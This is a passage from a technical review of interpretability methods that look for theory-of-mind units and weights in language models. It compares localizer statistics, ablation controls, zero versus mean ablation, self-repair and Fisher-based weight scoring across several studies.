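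Tsvilodub and colleagues kept only units whose difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, and applied the 1% limit if too many passed. One of their strictest selections often contained less than 1% of a model's units.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 131,072 units, $p$ must then be below $0.05 / 131{,}072$, or about 0.0000004. With ten stories of each kind, a unit's two averages would have to differ by about three and a half standard deviations, which is a very large difference. With the 200 target and 400 control stories in the latent-beliefs suite, less than half a standard deviation is enough. A less strict correction limits the expected share of false positives among the selected units. AlKhamissi and colleagues used it to describe how language selectivity varies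 with depth, but not to select units.

No correction helps if the stories are not independent. GPT-5 wrote the new stories for Tsvilodub and colleagues in batches of twenty, and stories from the same batch may share plots and phrases. A hundred such stories provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones, so the p-values are probably too small.

With a very large set of stories, by contrast, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Far more than 1% of the units may then pass the test, so the arbitrary limit again determines how many are selected.

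### Block outputs, internal neurons and directions

The theory-of-mind localizers select units from the outputs of whole blocks. Each block adds to a running total, so a difference that appears in one layer can persist in later layers. If block 5 adds 0.5 to coordinate 200 whenever a story is about a person, and no later block cancels it, coordinate 200 will show the same difference in every later layer. The 1,311 selected units might then include the same coordinate more than twenty times. A selected unit's layer is therefore where the difference is visible, which may be well after the layer that produced it.

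Jamaa and colleagues suspect that block outputs are too coarse for complex reasoning and suggest looking at the activations inside each block. Han, Andreas and colleagues did this for six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They examined feed-forward neurons, the internal values that a feed-forward network computes before adding its result to the residual stream. Nine of their 46 tasks involved social reasoning about beliefs and goals, emotions, relationships and norms.

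They also replaced the t-test. Each item came in two versions with different correct answers. In one, Ali has just won a competition and feels joyful; in the other, Ali has lost and feels sad. Each neuron received the score

$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation in each version and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. The last factor, the gradient, is the change in that preference for a small change in the neuron. Suppose one neuron differs by 2 between the versions but has a gradient of 0.01, while another differs by 0.3 and has a gradient of 0.5. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.15. If both vary equally from item to item, a t-test would rank the first one higher, although it hardly affects the answer.

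Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and also tested thresholds from 0.05% to 5%. They used only items that the model answered correctly in both versions, so the selection cannot result from the model failing to understand the task. The score is still an estimate, since it assumes that the effect of a small change can be scaled up to a large one. It also measures something different from the belief–photograph contrast. Both versions of Ali's story require the model to attribute an emotion, so the score favours neurons that determine which emotion the model names. It excludes neurons that function the same way in both versions but can include some that merely promote the word "joyful".

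All of these methods score units or neurons one at a time, so they can miss information that is spread across several coordinates, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues point out. Searching for directions instead of units would find this information, but it makes chance findings much more likely. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, there is almost always some direction that perfectly separates 20 stories into any two groups, including groups drawn at random. Researchers therefore have to test a direction on new stories before they can conclude anything from it.

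### Requiring every comparison to agree

The latent-beliefs suite has two kinds of target story and four kinds of control. The simple approach pools all the targets and all the controls and computes one $t$ per unit. A unit can then score well because of a single kind of story. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore also tried the minimum-statistic rule from brain imaging, which compares every target set with every control set and gives the unit its lowest result:

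$$m_i = \min_{j,k} \; t_i\!\left(T_j, C_k\right).$$

Here $T_j$ is one of the target sets and $C_k$ is one of the control sets. Suppose there are two target sets, false beliefs (F) and desires (D), and two control sets, photographs (P) and descriptions of people (H). Each set has 100 stories, and the standard deviation within each set is 1. The table gives the results for four invented units.

| What the unit responds to | Average for F, D, P, H | F vs P | F vs H | D vs P | D vs H | Pooled $t$ | Minimum |
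|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs only | 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Any mention of people | 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0.8 | 5.7 | 0 | 5.7 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Both kinds of mental state | 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| False beliefs and descriptions of people | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | −2.8 | 0 | −2.8 |

The pooled test barely distinguishes the first three units. The minimum separates them clearly, because only the third responds more to both kinds of mental-state story than to both kinds of control. The rule excludes the person detector because one of the control sets includes people, but it could not exclude a unit that responds to a feature found in all the target stories and none of the controls.

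Tsvilodub and colleagues describe taking each unit's lowest $t$, testing whether it is significant, and then ranking units by its absolute value. Applied literally, this procedure gives the fourth unit the same rank as the third, even though the fourth responds less to desires than to descriptions of people and would fail the pooled test. It also ranks a unit that responds much more to the controls by its largest difference instead of its smallest. Accepting only positive minimums would avoid both problems.

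Brain researchers often state the rule in terms of p-values, requiring the largest one across all the comparisons to fall below the threshold. *Shaping the physical world to our ends*, for example, counted a block of brain tissue only if it passed in all four contrasts, two of them from a task about other people's minds. It corrected the threshold for multiple tests and required the blocks to form groups of at least 100 adjacent ones. The last requirement has no obvious counterpart in a transformer, where the numbering of the units within a layer is arbitrary.

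The simple and strict rules shared 50% of their selected units for the latent-beliefs suite and 66% for the communicative-intent suite. Two random selections of 1% of the units would share only about 1% of their picks, so the agreement is far above chance, but a large part of each selection still depends on the rule. The units that the rules don't share don't necessarily respond to only one kind of story, because a unit can pass every comparison and still be left out when others score higher.

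### How well the selections hold up

Tsvilodub and colleagues tested their selections with ten-fold cross-validation. They chose units with 90% of the stories, recorded those units' activations on the other 10%, and tested whether the activations still differed between target and control at $p < 0.05$. They did this ten times, holding out a different tenth each time.

| Selection | Rounds with a significant difference |
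|---|---|
| Economic games; moral intent; all four suites pooled | At least 9 of 10 |
| Latent beliefs, simple rule; communicative intent, simple rule | At least 8 of 10 |
| Latent beliefs, strict rule; communicative intent, strict rule | 5 to 7 of 10 |

If the units had been selected by chance, about one round in twenty would have been significant, so even the strict selections did much better than chance. But the ten rounds are not independent, because any two of them share most of the stories used for selection. The test was also two-sided, so a difference in the wrong direction would count as a success.

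The ranking is not a good basis for deciding which suite is best for finding theory of mind. In the games, where only the question differs, a unit that responds to the question's wording would pass in nearly every round. The strict rule removes some of these units, which may partly explain its lower score, although Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that its selections are simply noisier.

The layers containing the selected units also differed between suites. Units from the latent-beliefs suite were mostly in the middle and late layers, as were those from the games, while units from the communicative-intent suite were concentrated in the last layers. These patterns were similar across model sizes. With only ten stories of each kind, AlKhamissi and colleagues had found theory-of-mind units scattered across the layers, whereas their units for language and arithmetic formed clusters. They suggest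 that the small number of stories may explain the scatter. That is plausible, because units selected by chance would on average be spread evenly over the layers, but the two studies also read the activations at different tokens, which may have contributed to the difference.

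## What happens when the selected units are switched off

A unit can respond differently to stories about beliefs and stories about photographs even if the model can work out where a character will look for her keys without it. To test whether the model needs the selected units, researchers switch them off and measure its accuracy on new questions. How to interpret a drop in accuracy depends on what they compare it with.

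### Three kinds of control

Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the intact model, $A_S$ its accuracy with the selected units off, and $A_C$ its accuracy with the same number of control units off. The evidence that the selected units are necessary is the excess harm,

$$(A_0 - A_S) - (A_0 - A_C) = A_C - A_S.$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 65% with the selected units switched off and to 67% with the control units switched off, the selected units lower accuracy by 15 points when switched off, only 2 more than the control units.

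The most common control is to switch off random units, which tests whether removing any 1% of the units would do the same damage. A single random set may happen to include an important unit, so researchers draw several. The number of draws limits what they can conclude about one model. With three random sets, a selected set that was no different from them would still have a one-in-four chance of doing the most harm. The chance falls to one in 16 with 15 random sets and to 5% with 19.

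The random units should also come from the same layers as the selected ones. Damage in an early layer carries through every later layer, while damage in the last layer can affect only the output. If the selected units are mostly in late layers and the random ones are spread evenly across layers, switching off the random set will tend to do more damage because more of its units are in early layers.

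Another control is to remove the units that the localizer ranks as least selective. If removing them does less damage than removing the selected units, the ranking carries some information about importance. But a unit can be important without being selective. For example, a unit might have a high value when a character has a drawer in mind and a low value when the character has a pocket in mind. Its average over many stories may be the same for beliefs and photographs, which gives it a $t$ near zero and puts it in the control group. Yet removing it could damage the answer about Nadia more than removing a unit that only marks that somebody has a belief.

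Tests of unrelated abilities show whether the ablation has damaged the model in general. Comparing the effects of ablating two sets of units cannot show this if every test involves theory of mind.

### The language units

The method has one clear success, with language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for these units in ten models by comparing 240 sentences with 240 strings of non-words. They then removed the selected units, between 0.125% and 1% of each model's total, and tested the models on three language benchmarks. For comparison, they removed three random sets of the same size.

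Removing the most selective 0.125% of the units had an effect of $d = 0.8$, compared with $d = 0.1$ for random units. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and by convention 0.8 is large. The average score over the ten models fell from 73.3% to 61.0% without the language units and to 73.0% without random ones. Removing 1% of the units lowered the average to 44.8% for language units and 70.9% for random ones.

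The damage is also obvious in the models' writing. Every intact model continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral-7B without its top 1% of language units produced "fox" and then "fool" over and over. With random units removed, four of the five models shown still completed the sentence correctly, and the smallest, Gemma-2B, wrote about a lazy lamb.

Sensitivity varied between models. Gemma-2B lost 24 points when AlKhamissi and colleagues removed 46 language units. Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 2 points when they removed 163, but 21 when they removed 1% of its units. The effect was in the same direction in all ten models, and the gap between selected and random units was so wide that the choice of benchmark or the luck of three random draws hardly matters.

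These results are strong evidence that the models need their language units, but not that those units serve only language. In people, damage confined to the language areas leaves arithmetic and theory of mind largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that their models don't show this separation, because they cannot understand any task given in words once the language units are off. The contrast between sentences and strings of non-words is also crude, since almost everything a language model does with a sentence is useless for non-words. Belief and photograph stories, by comparison, share most of their processing.

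### Mixed results in ten models

AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the ten belief stories and ten photograph stories on ten models trained to follow instructions. They removed the top 1% of units and measured accuracy on ToMi's false-belief and true-belief questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the figures for random units are averaged over three draws.

| Model | False belief: intact | Selected off | Random off | True belief: intact | Selected off | Random off |
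|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 63.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 86.4 | 98.5 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 41.7 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 60.1 |
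| Llama-2-7B | 23.8 | 20.8 | 32.5 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 85.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 46.0 | 45.5 | 48.4 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues count four models as having specialised theory-of-mind units, and the first four rows fit that description. In these models, false-belief accuracy fell by 14 to 16 points when the selected units were switched off and by 4 to 10 points when random units were, while true-belief accuracy hardly changed. The researchers report a highly significant difference for the four, but these models were included in the test because they showed the difference, so its significance means little.

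A model's false-belief score can also fall because the model becomes more inclined to name the object's present location, whatever the characters know. Switching off the selected units in Phi-3.5-mini lowered its false-belief score by 33 points and raised its true-belief score by 12, so that it named the present location almost every time. Switching off random units had nearly the same effect.

Averaging the two scores removes much of this bias, since a model that always names the same kind of location gets 50%. Switching off the selected units lowered this average more than switching off random ones, by 2.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.0 in Mistral-7B and 3.8 in Gemma. In Llama-2-13B, it lowered the average slightly less. The evidence for specialised units is therefore weaker than the false-belief column suggests, even in the models where it is strongest.

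Before any units were removed, the last three models averaged between 48% and 52% over the two kinds of question. They already could not distinguish the cases, so removing units could do little further damage. Removing random units even raised their false-belief scores, presumably by weakening the bias towards the present location.

In Qwen2.5-3B, removing random units did far more damage than removing the selected ones. The random-unit result is an average over three draws, so it cannot show whether all three were harmful or one was disastrous. The model's false-belief accuracy was 47% after 1% of its units were removed at random, but 64% after 2% were. Removing twice as many units should not normally do less harm, so much of the result must depend on which units were drawn. When 2% were removed, the selected units' extra harm over random ones grew from 5 points to 26 in Mistral-7B and appeared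 in Phi-3.5-mini (20 points), but in Qwen2.5-7B removing random units did 30 points more damage than removing the selected ones.

Switching off the selected units did more harm on false-belief questions than switching off random ones in seven of the ten models, the same in one and less in two. The average excess was 2.9 points, and a paired t-test on the ten differences gives $t = 0.73$ and $p \approx 0.49$, which is no evidence of an effect. Without Qwen2.5-3B, the same test gives $t = 3.9$ and $p < 0.01$. There is no good reason to leave that model out, but a conclusion that depends on one model out of ten is not secure.

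### No difference in eleven models

Jamaa and colleagues used the same 20 stories on 11 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They set the top-ranked 1% of units to zero and tested the models on false-belief questions from ToMi, OpenToM and FANToM. As controls, they zeroed 15 random sets of units and the bottom-ranked 1%. Zeroing the top units did not do significantly more harm than either control, and zeroing the bottom ones also affected performance.

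The results of the two experiments differ less than their conclusions, although this one seems to contradict the four positive models. Jamaa and colleagues averaged over models with a paired t-test, and the earlier results would have failed the same test. The mix of models may also have mattered. Only four of the 11 models appear in the table above: Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and the two small Qwen models. Of these, Llama-3.1-8B is the only one where switching off the selected units did clearly more harm than switching off random ones. Five of the 11 are Qwen2.5 models, so if something about that family makes random ablation unusually harmful, it would have a large effect on the average.

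The test could also have missed a moderate effect. With 11 models, the average difference is significant only if it exceeds about two thirds of the standard deviation between models. The true difference would have to be nearly one standard deviation for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The nonsignificant result therefore does not rule out an effect of the size that AlKhamissi and colleagues saw in their better cases.

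Jamaa and colleagues used a signed ranking, so the bottom units are those that favour photograph stories, rather than those that do not distinguish the two kinds of story. They did not expect switching off these units to cause harm. The instructions for the code released by AlKhamissi and colleagues call the bottom units "least-selective", which is accurate only if the ranking ignores the sign. The comparison with random units is therefore more informative than the comparison with bottom units.

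Switching off units drawn at random, in 15 separate draws, did about as much damage as switching off those chosen by the theory of mind localizer, which still counts against the localizer. Jamaa and colleagues also found that switching off units chosen with an arithmetic localizer impaired theory of mind more than switching off its units did. They conclude that the contrast may not identify causally relevant units, at least with so few stories.

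### A small excess in twenty models

Tsvilodub and colleagues used many more stories and more models. They applied eight localizers to each of 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Five localizers used the simple rule, with one for each of the four suites of stories and one for all four together. The other three used the strict rule, which requires every comparison to agree. For each localizer, they set the selected units to zero and tested the model, then did the same with an equal number of units whose t-values were closest to zero.

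The paper reports a general causal role for the selected units. Averaged over models and localizers, switching them off lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 (95% credible interval 0.14 to 0.35). This drop was 0.06 larger than the drop from the control ablation (0.02 to 0.11). A 95% credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the statistical model. Both intervals exclude zero, so both effects count as credible.

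These numbers are not differences in accuracy. They come from a beta regression, a method for outcomes between 0 and 1, which Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted with the software package brms. The paper does not state the scale, but by default brms models the log odds of the average,

$$\operatorname{logit}(A) = \log\frac{A}{1-A}.$$

On that scale, the effect on a model in percentage points depends on its accuracy before ablation. For a model with 70% accuracy, the log odds are 0.85. Ablating the selected units subtracts 0.25, which leaves 0.60, or 64.5% accuracy. Ablating the control units subtracts about 0.19, which leaves 65.9%. Switching off the selected units therefore lowers accuracy by 5.5 points and switching off the control units lowers it by 4.1. The difference is 1.4 points, with an interval from roughly 0.5 to 2.5. About three quarters of the drop would also have occurred with units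 chosen for not responding to the contrast.

Even this small excess is not typical of the localizers. The table shows the results for each localizer, again on the log-odds scale. The figures for the control units are the total drop minus the excess.

| Localizer | Drop, selected off | Drop, control off | Excess, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.49 [0.36, 0.61] |
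| Latent beliefs, simple rule | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.27 [0.14, 0.40] |
| Latent beliefs, strict rule | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.14 [0.00, 0.27] |
| Latent beliefs and communicative intent, strict rule | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 [−0.17, 0.09] |
| Communicative intent, simple rule | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.05 [−0.19, 0.08] |
| All four suites | 0.22 | 0.27 | −0.05 [−0.19, 0.08] |
| Moral intent | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.11 [−0.24, 0.02] |
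| Communicative intent, strict rule | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.12 [−0.24, 0.02] |

Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that two suites produce the whole effect. For the other five localizers, switching off the control units did slightly more harm on average than switching off the selected ones. Without the economic games, the average excess across the remaining seven is less than 0.01. The overall figure of 0.06 is an average over one particular collection of localizers, and a different collection could easily have given zero or 0.2.

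The drop from removing control units varies almost as much as the drop from removing selected ones. Removing the units selected with all four suites caused a drop of 0.22, close to the 0.26 for the strict latent-beliefs localizer. The first has a negative excess and the second a positive one mainly because removing their control units caused such different drops (0.27 and 0.12). Each localizer had only one control set per model, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking reflects the localizers and how much it reflects their controls. Testing several random control sets for each localizer would have helped.

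The games have the largest excess, which would be about 11 points for a model that starts at 70%. However, the two questions in this suite call for different kinds of answer. In the example about Nora and Ben, the answer to the belief question is a clause about Nora's intentions, and the answer to the control question is a sum of money. Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded the activations just before the answer, so some selected units may help a model to start an ordinary phrase instead of a number. Switching off such units would lower scores on many of the benchmarks. Consistent with this, the games were the only localizer for which switching off the selected units also credibly reduced scores on two general language benchmarks, by 0.36.

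The latent-beliefs result is smaller but more convincing. Under the simple rule, the excess was about 6 points for a model that started at 70%, and the drop on the language benchmarks was not credible (0.20, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.50). That interval includes a drop as large as the one in theory of mind, so it does not rule out general damage. The strict rule gave a smaller excess, though the two rules did not differ credibly. They shared only half their units, and Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that a subset of the selected units may cause the effect.

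The communicative-intent localizers failed, which Tsvilodub and colleagues call puzzling. One possible reason is that their units lie mostly in the last layers, where there is little computation left to disrupt. If the matching control units lie earlier, switching them off could do more harm even if they have nothing to do with communication. Some of the strict selections also contained fewer than 1% of the units, and removing fewer units usually does less damage.

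The regression included a model's size and whether it had been fine-tuned, but had no separate terms for individual models or datasets. Ignoring their different starting points makes the comparison noisier than necessary, while ignoring that some models react more strongly to ablation can make the interval too narrow for conclusions about other models. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found no credible difference between model sizes, but their intervals were too wide to rule out a considerable one.

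### Why the three studies disagree

The number of stories may explain part of the difference in results. Twenty stories leave a lot to chance, and Tsvilodub and colleagues say they found an effect where earlier work had not because they used more stories. But the number of stories cannot explain the whole difference, because the localizer with all 1,400 stories had a negative excess. The studies also differ in almost every other respect.

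| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 10, up to 13 billion parameters | 11, up to 72 billion | 20, up to 72 billion |
| Stories per localizer | 20 | 20 | 200 to 1,400 |
| Units removed | 1% or 2% | 1% | Up to 1% |
| Control units | Random, 3 draws | Random, 15 draws; lowest $t$ | $t$ closest to zero |
| Theory-of-mind tests | ToMi | False beliefs in ToMi, OpenToM and FANToM | Varied datasets on which the model beats chance |
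| Scoring | Probability of each answer | Letter that the model generates | Average probability per token of each answer |
| Comparison | Model by model | Average over models | Regression over models and localizers |

The tests used by Jamaa and colleagues and by Tsvilodub and colleagues overlap little. Tsvilodub and colleagues used only datasets on which the intact model performed above chance. ToMi met this condition for only six of their 20 models, and OpenToM's questions about where a character thinks an object is met it for none. They did not include FANToM. Most of their theory-of-mind score came from other material, such as questions about emotions, social relations and the motives behind an action. Both studies could therefore be right, since the selected units might matter for judging how somebody feels but not for saying where they will look.

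Restricting the test to tasks that a model can do is sensible, since Falcon-7B, at 50%, has no ability to lose. But the restriction also makes any ablation look more harmful. Suppose a model has no ability on five datasets but scores above chance on one by luck. The researchers keep that one, and any disturbance to the model is then likely to bring the score back towards chance. This inflates the drops from the selected and control units alike, so it may account for some of the 0.25 but should largely cancel in the excess.

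A model's score can depend heavily on how the test is run. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 97.8% of the ToMi false-belief questions right when AlKhamissi and colleagues tested it. Tsvilodub and colleagues left ToMi out for the same model, which implies that it did not beat chance in their test. Both groups used the same instruction and compared the probabilities of the answers. The remaining differences, such as how they formatted the prompt and whether they averaged over tokens, apparently changed the score by more than 40 points, while removing the selected units changed it by 4.

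Jamaa and colleagues had the models generate the letter of an answer, so that they could score short answers and full sentences in the same way. This requires a model to also connect "the drawer" with option A and then produce an A. An ablation that disrupts this step lowers the score without affecting any reasoning about beliefs, and ablating random units can do that as easily as ablating selected ones. Comparing the probabilities of the answers avoids this step, but a model that can no longer write a coherent sentence may still give the right answer the higher probability.

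Accuracy also does not capture changes that leave the answer the same. If the log odds in favour of "drawer" fall from 3 to 0.5, the model still answers correctly and the ablation seems to have done nothing, whereas a much smaller fall, from 0.2 to −0.1, makes the answer wrong. Reporting the log odds, as Trott and colleagues did for intact models, would make small effects easier to detect and the results less dependent on how close each model was to changing its answer.

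### Zeros and averages

Setting a unit to zero is the simplest way to switch it off, but zero is not necessarily a neutral value. Suppose a unit's activation in ordinary text is always between 4 and 6. Later layers were trained on values in that range, so they have never received a zero from this unit. Their output may therefore have little to do with the information the unit carried.

The unit's activation can be split into an average and a part that varies, $x = \mu + v$. If $g$ is the change in the log odds of the right answer for a small change in the unit, then the approximate effects are

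$$\text{zero ablation: } -g(\mu + v), \qquad \text{mean ablation: } -g\,v.$$

With $\mu = 5$, $v = 0.4$ and $g = 0.3$, zeroing the unit lowers the log odds by 1.62, and replacing it with its average lowers them by 0.12. More than 90% of the drop from zeroing comes from the constant part, which is the same in every story and so carries no information about Nadia. The approximation is also least reliable for large changes, such as those zeroing produces.

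Zeroing can also affect units that the researchers did not touch. Before each attention or feed-forward step, a transformer rescales the residual stream according to its overall size. If one coordinate is 30 and the others together have a length of 40, the whole vector has a length of 50. Zeroing the large coordinate reduces the length to 40, so the rescaling makes every other coordinate 25% larger than it would have been.

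The effect of ablation also depends on which units are zeroed. The theory-of-mind localizers select units from the residual stream, so zeroing a coordinate after layer 20 erases everything the first 20 layers wrote there, including information unrelated to the contrast. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random 1% of the units would include about 1,130 of the 4,096 coordinates in at least one layer. If a localizer selects the same coordinates in 20 successive layers, its 1% would include only about 66. Random ablation would then damage a much larger part of the residual stream, which could help explain why it is sometimes so harmful. A fairer control would use the same layer pattern as the selected units, but on other coordinates with activations of similar size.

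Mean ablation avoids the problem of the constant part, but the researcher has to choose what to average over. Suppose a unit averages 1.4 for belief stories and 0.6 for photograph stories. If the replacement value is 1.4, the later layers receive the value typical of a belief story on every test question, and the ablation will probably do little. If it is 0.6, they receive the value typical of a photograph story. The first choice removes differences among belief stories, while the second also removes the difference between belief and photograph stories that the localizer was designed to detect.

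An average can also create a state that never occurs. If two units have the values 3 and 1 for the drawer and 1 and 3 for the pocket, their average is 2 and 2, which doesn't correspond to either belief. Copying the values from another real story avoids this problem, but it also brings in information from that story, which may lead the model to answer "the pocket". A wrong answer would then be evidence that the units carry a belief, which is different from showing that the model fails without them.

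Tsvilodub and colleagues list zeroing as one of the design choices that could affect their results. None of the three studies repeated its theory-of-mind experiment with units set to their average values instead of zero. Subtracting the harm from switching off control units removes the side effects of zeroing only if those effects are similar in both sets, and nobody matched the sets for the size of their activations. The small excess harm in the 20 models could therefore partly reflect how far the selected units' activations normally are from zero. It could also be an underestimate if the control units normally have larger activations.

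### Compensation by later layers

Ablation can also understate a unit's importance, because later parts of the model sometimes make up for some of the loss. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair.

Suppose the log odds in favour of "drawer" are 4 in the intact model. Component A contributes 2, component B contributes 1, and everything else contributes 1. If B does the same thing with or without A, removing A leaves log odds of 2. But B may depend on what A has already written. If it contributes less when the answer is already clear, then B might rise from 1 to 2.5 once A is gone, which leaves 3.5. The measured effect of removing A is 0.5, although its direct contribution was 2:

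$$\text{measured effect} = \text{direct contribution} - \text{compensation}.$$

This can happen just because B responds to the contents of the residual stream, as every component does, without any part of the model detecting the damage. Rescaling the residual stream can have a similar effect, because when one large contribution is removed, rescaling makes the remaining ones larger. Redundancy is another possibility. If two groups of units both represent that Nadia missed the move, and either is enough for the right answer, removing one group has no effect, but removing both has a large effect.

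In the experiments on block outputs, a later block can also write the missing information back into the same coordinate. This usually helps a model recover from random ablation, which removes a given coordinate in only one or two layers. It may not help if the localizer selected the coordinate in every later layer, because the researchers then erase it again after each block. Compensation can therefore favour either set of units, and the usual controls do not remove it.

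To measure compensation, researchers can compare a component's direct contribution to the final log odds with how much the log odds change when it is removed. They can also repeat the removal while holding later components at their values from the intact run, so they can't respond. If the answer then changes much more than it did in the ordinary ablation, the later components were compensating. Removing components in pairs takes more work but can reveal redundancy that single removals miss.

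These possibilities make it hard to draw a negative conclusion from the 11 models of Jamaa and colleagues. The models may not use the selected units, or they may use them and compensate for their loss. But possible compensation is not a reason to assume that the units matter. The models could also have compensated for the loss of their language units, yet removing 0.125% of the model still did severe damage.

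## Finding the weights that theory-of-mind answers depend on

Researchers can search a model's weights instead of its units, looking for those that would most disturb the answers about Nadia's keys if changed. Wu, Guo and colleagues did this for 15 open models in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, a preprint from April 2025. They report that changing as little as 0.001% of a model's weights can damage its theory of mind.

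### Scoring weights by squared gradients

Changing billions of weights one at a time would take far too long, so Wu and colleagues estimate the effect of each change with calculus. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on question $i$, which is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. If each weight $\theta_j$ changes by a small amount $\delta_j$, the average loss changes by approximately

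$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \sum_j g_j \delta_j + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \sum_k H_{jk}\, \delta_j \delta_k,$$

where $g_j$ is the slope of the loss for weight $j$ and $H$ describes how the slopes themselves change. Wu and colleagues drop the first sum because slopes are close to zero late in training. They also drop every term that pairs two different weights, which leaves one number per weight, $H_{jj}$. They estimate it by averaging squared gradients over $n$ questions:

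$$H_{jj} \approx F_{jj} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2.$$

These numbers form the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's predictions depend on its weights. Squaring the slopes keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling. If raising a weight helps with one story and hurts equally with another, its average slope before squaring is zero, even though both answers depend on it.

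The approximations are less safe for belief stories than for ordinary text, because training brings the slopes close to zero for the text a model learned from but not necessarily for belief stories. Questions that the model gets wrong also contribute more to the score. With two possible answers, the gradient is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right one. Other things being equal, a question with $p = 0.2$ contributes 6,400 times as much to the score as one with $p = 0.99$. The method may therefore select weights that affect the model's mistakes more readily than weights that produce its correct answers. Han and colleagues avoided this in their search for neurons by using only items that the model answered correctly.

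Wu and colleagues justified ignoring pairs by sampling 100 weights from each matrix and finding that the paired terms were orders of magnitude smaller than the diagonal ones. But few pairs among 100 random weights from a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix share a row or column, whereas the selected weights cluster in a few dozen rows or columns. Weights in the same row or column have related gradients, so their paired terms could be much larger.

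### Subtracting the weights that ordinary text needs

Wu and colleagues selected a fixed share $\kappa$ of the highest-scoring weights in each matrix. Changing all the selected weights harmed theory of mind but also greatly increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

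They therefore scored the weights again on C4, a large collection of web text, and removed the top-scoring weights for web text from the first selection. If $m$ and $m'$ have a 1 for each weight selected with the stories and with web text, and a 0 for every other weight, the final mask is

$$m'' = m \odot (1 - m'),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. The table shows an invented matrix of five weights, with $\kappa = 40\%$.

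| Weight | Value | Gradient on story 1 | Gradient on story 2 | Story score | Web-text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 3 | −3 | 9 | 8 |
| B | −1.2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 6 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Weights A and B score above the cut-off for the stories, and A and C score above the cut-off for web text, so only B stays in the mask. A is removed because of its web-text score, even though it has the highest story score. B also has a high web-text score, but it falls just below the cut-off. Wu and colleagues replace each weight in the mask with the average of the unselected weights in its matrix, which here changes B from −1.2 to 0.3.

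Wu and colleagues also calculated the two scores differently. For the stories, they used only the loss on the final token, which is the answer, but for web text they used the loss on every token. The answer to a story question is nearly always a word from the story, such as "drawer", while most tokens in web text do not require the model to find one particular earlier word. Subtracting the web-text weights may therefore leave many weights that help the model retrieve words from a passage, whether or not anyone in it has a belief. Some of the questions used for selection were also about where the keys really were. Subtracting weights selected with false-photograph stories would have been a stricter test.

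### Large drops on true beliefs too

The test questions come from a set of 40 tasks by Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Half involve unexpected contents, such as a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and half involve an object that somebody moves. Each task has a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four. The controls matter because, as *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) notes, a respondent could pass false-belief tasks just by assuming the character will be wrong.

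Average accuracy fell from 61.69% to 49.00% in Llama-3-8B and from 66.88% to 43.44% in Qwen2.5-7B. Before subtraction, the masks covered 0.003% of each matrix in Llama-3-8B, or at most about 210,000 weights in total, and 0.004% of each matrix in Qwen2.5-7B. In the table, the false-belief figure is the average of two kinds of story and the true-belief figure is the average of six.

| Model | All questions (%) | False belief (%) | True belief (%) | Perplexity |
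|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7 to 49.0 | 57.0 to 26.0 | 63.3 to 56.7 | 6.14 to 7.46 |
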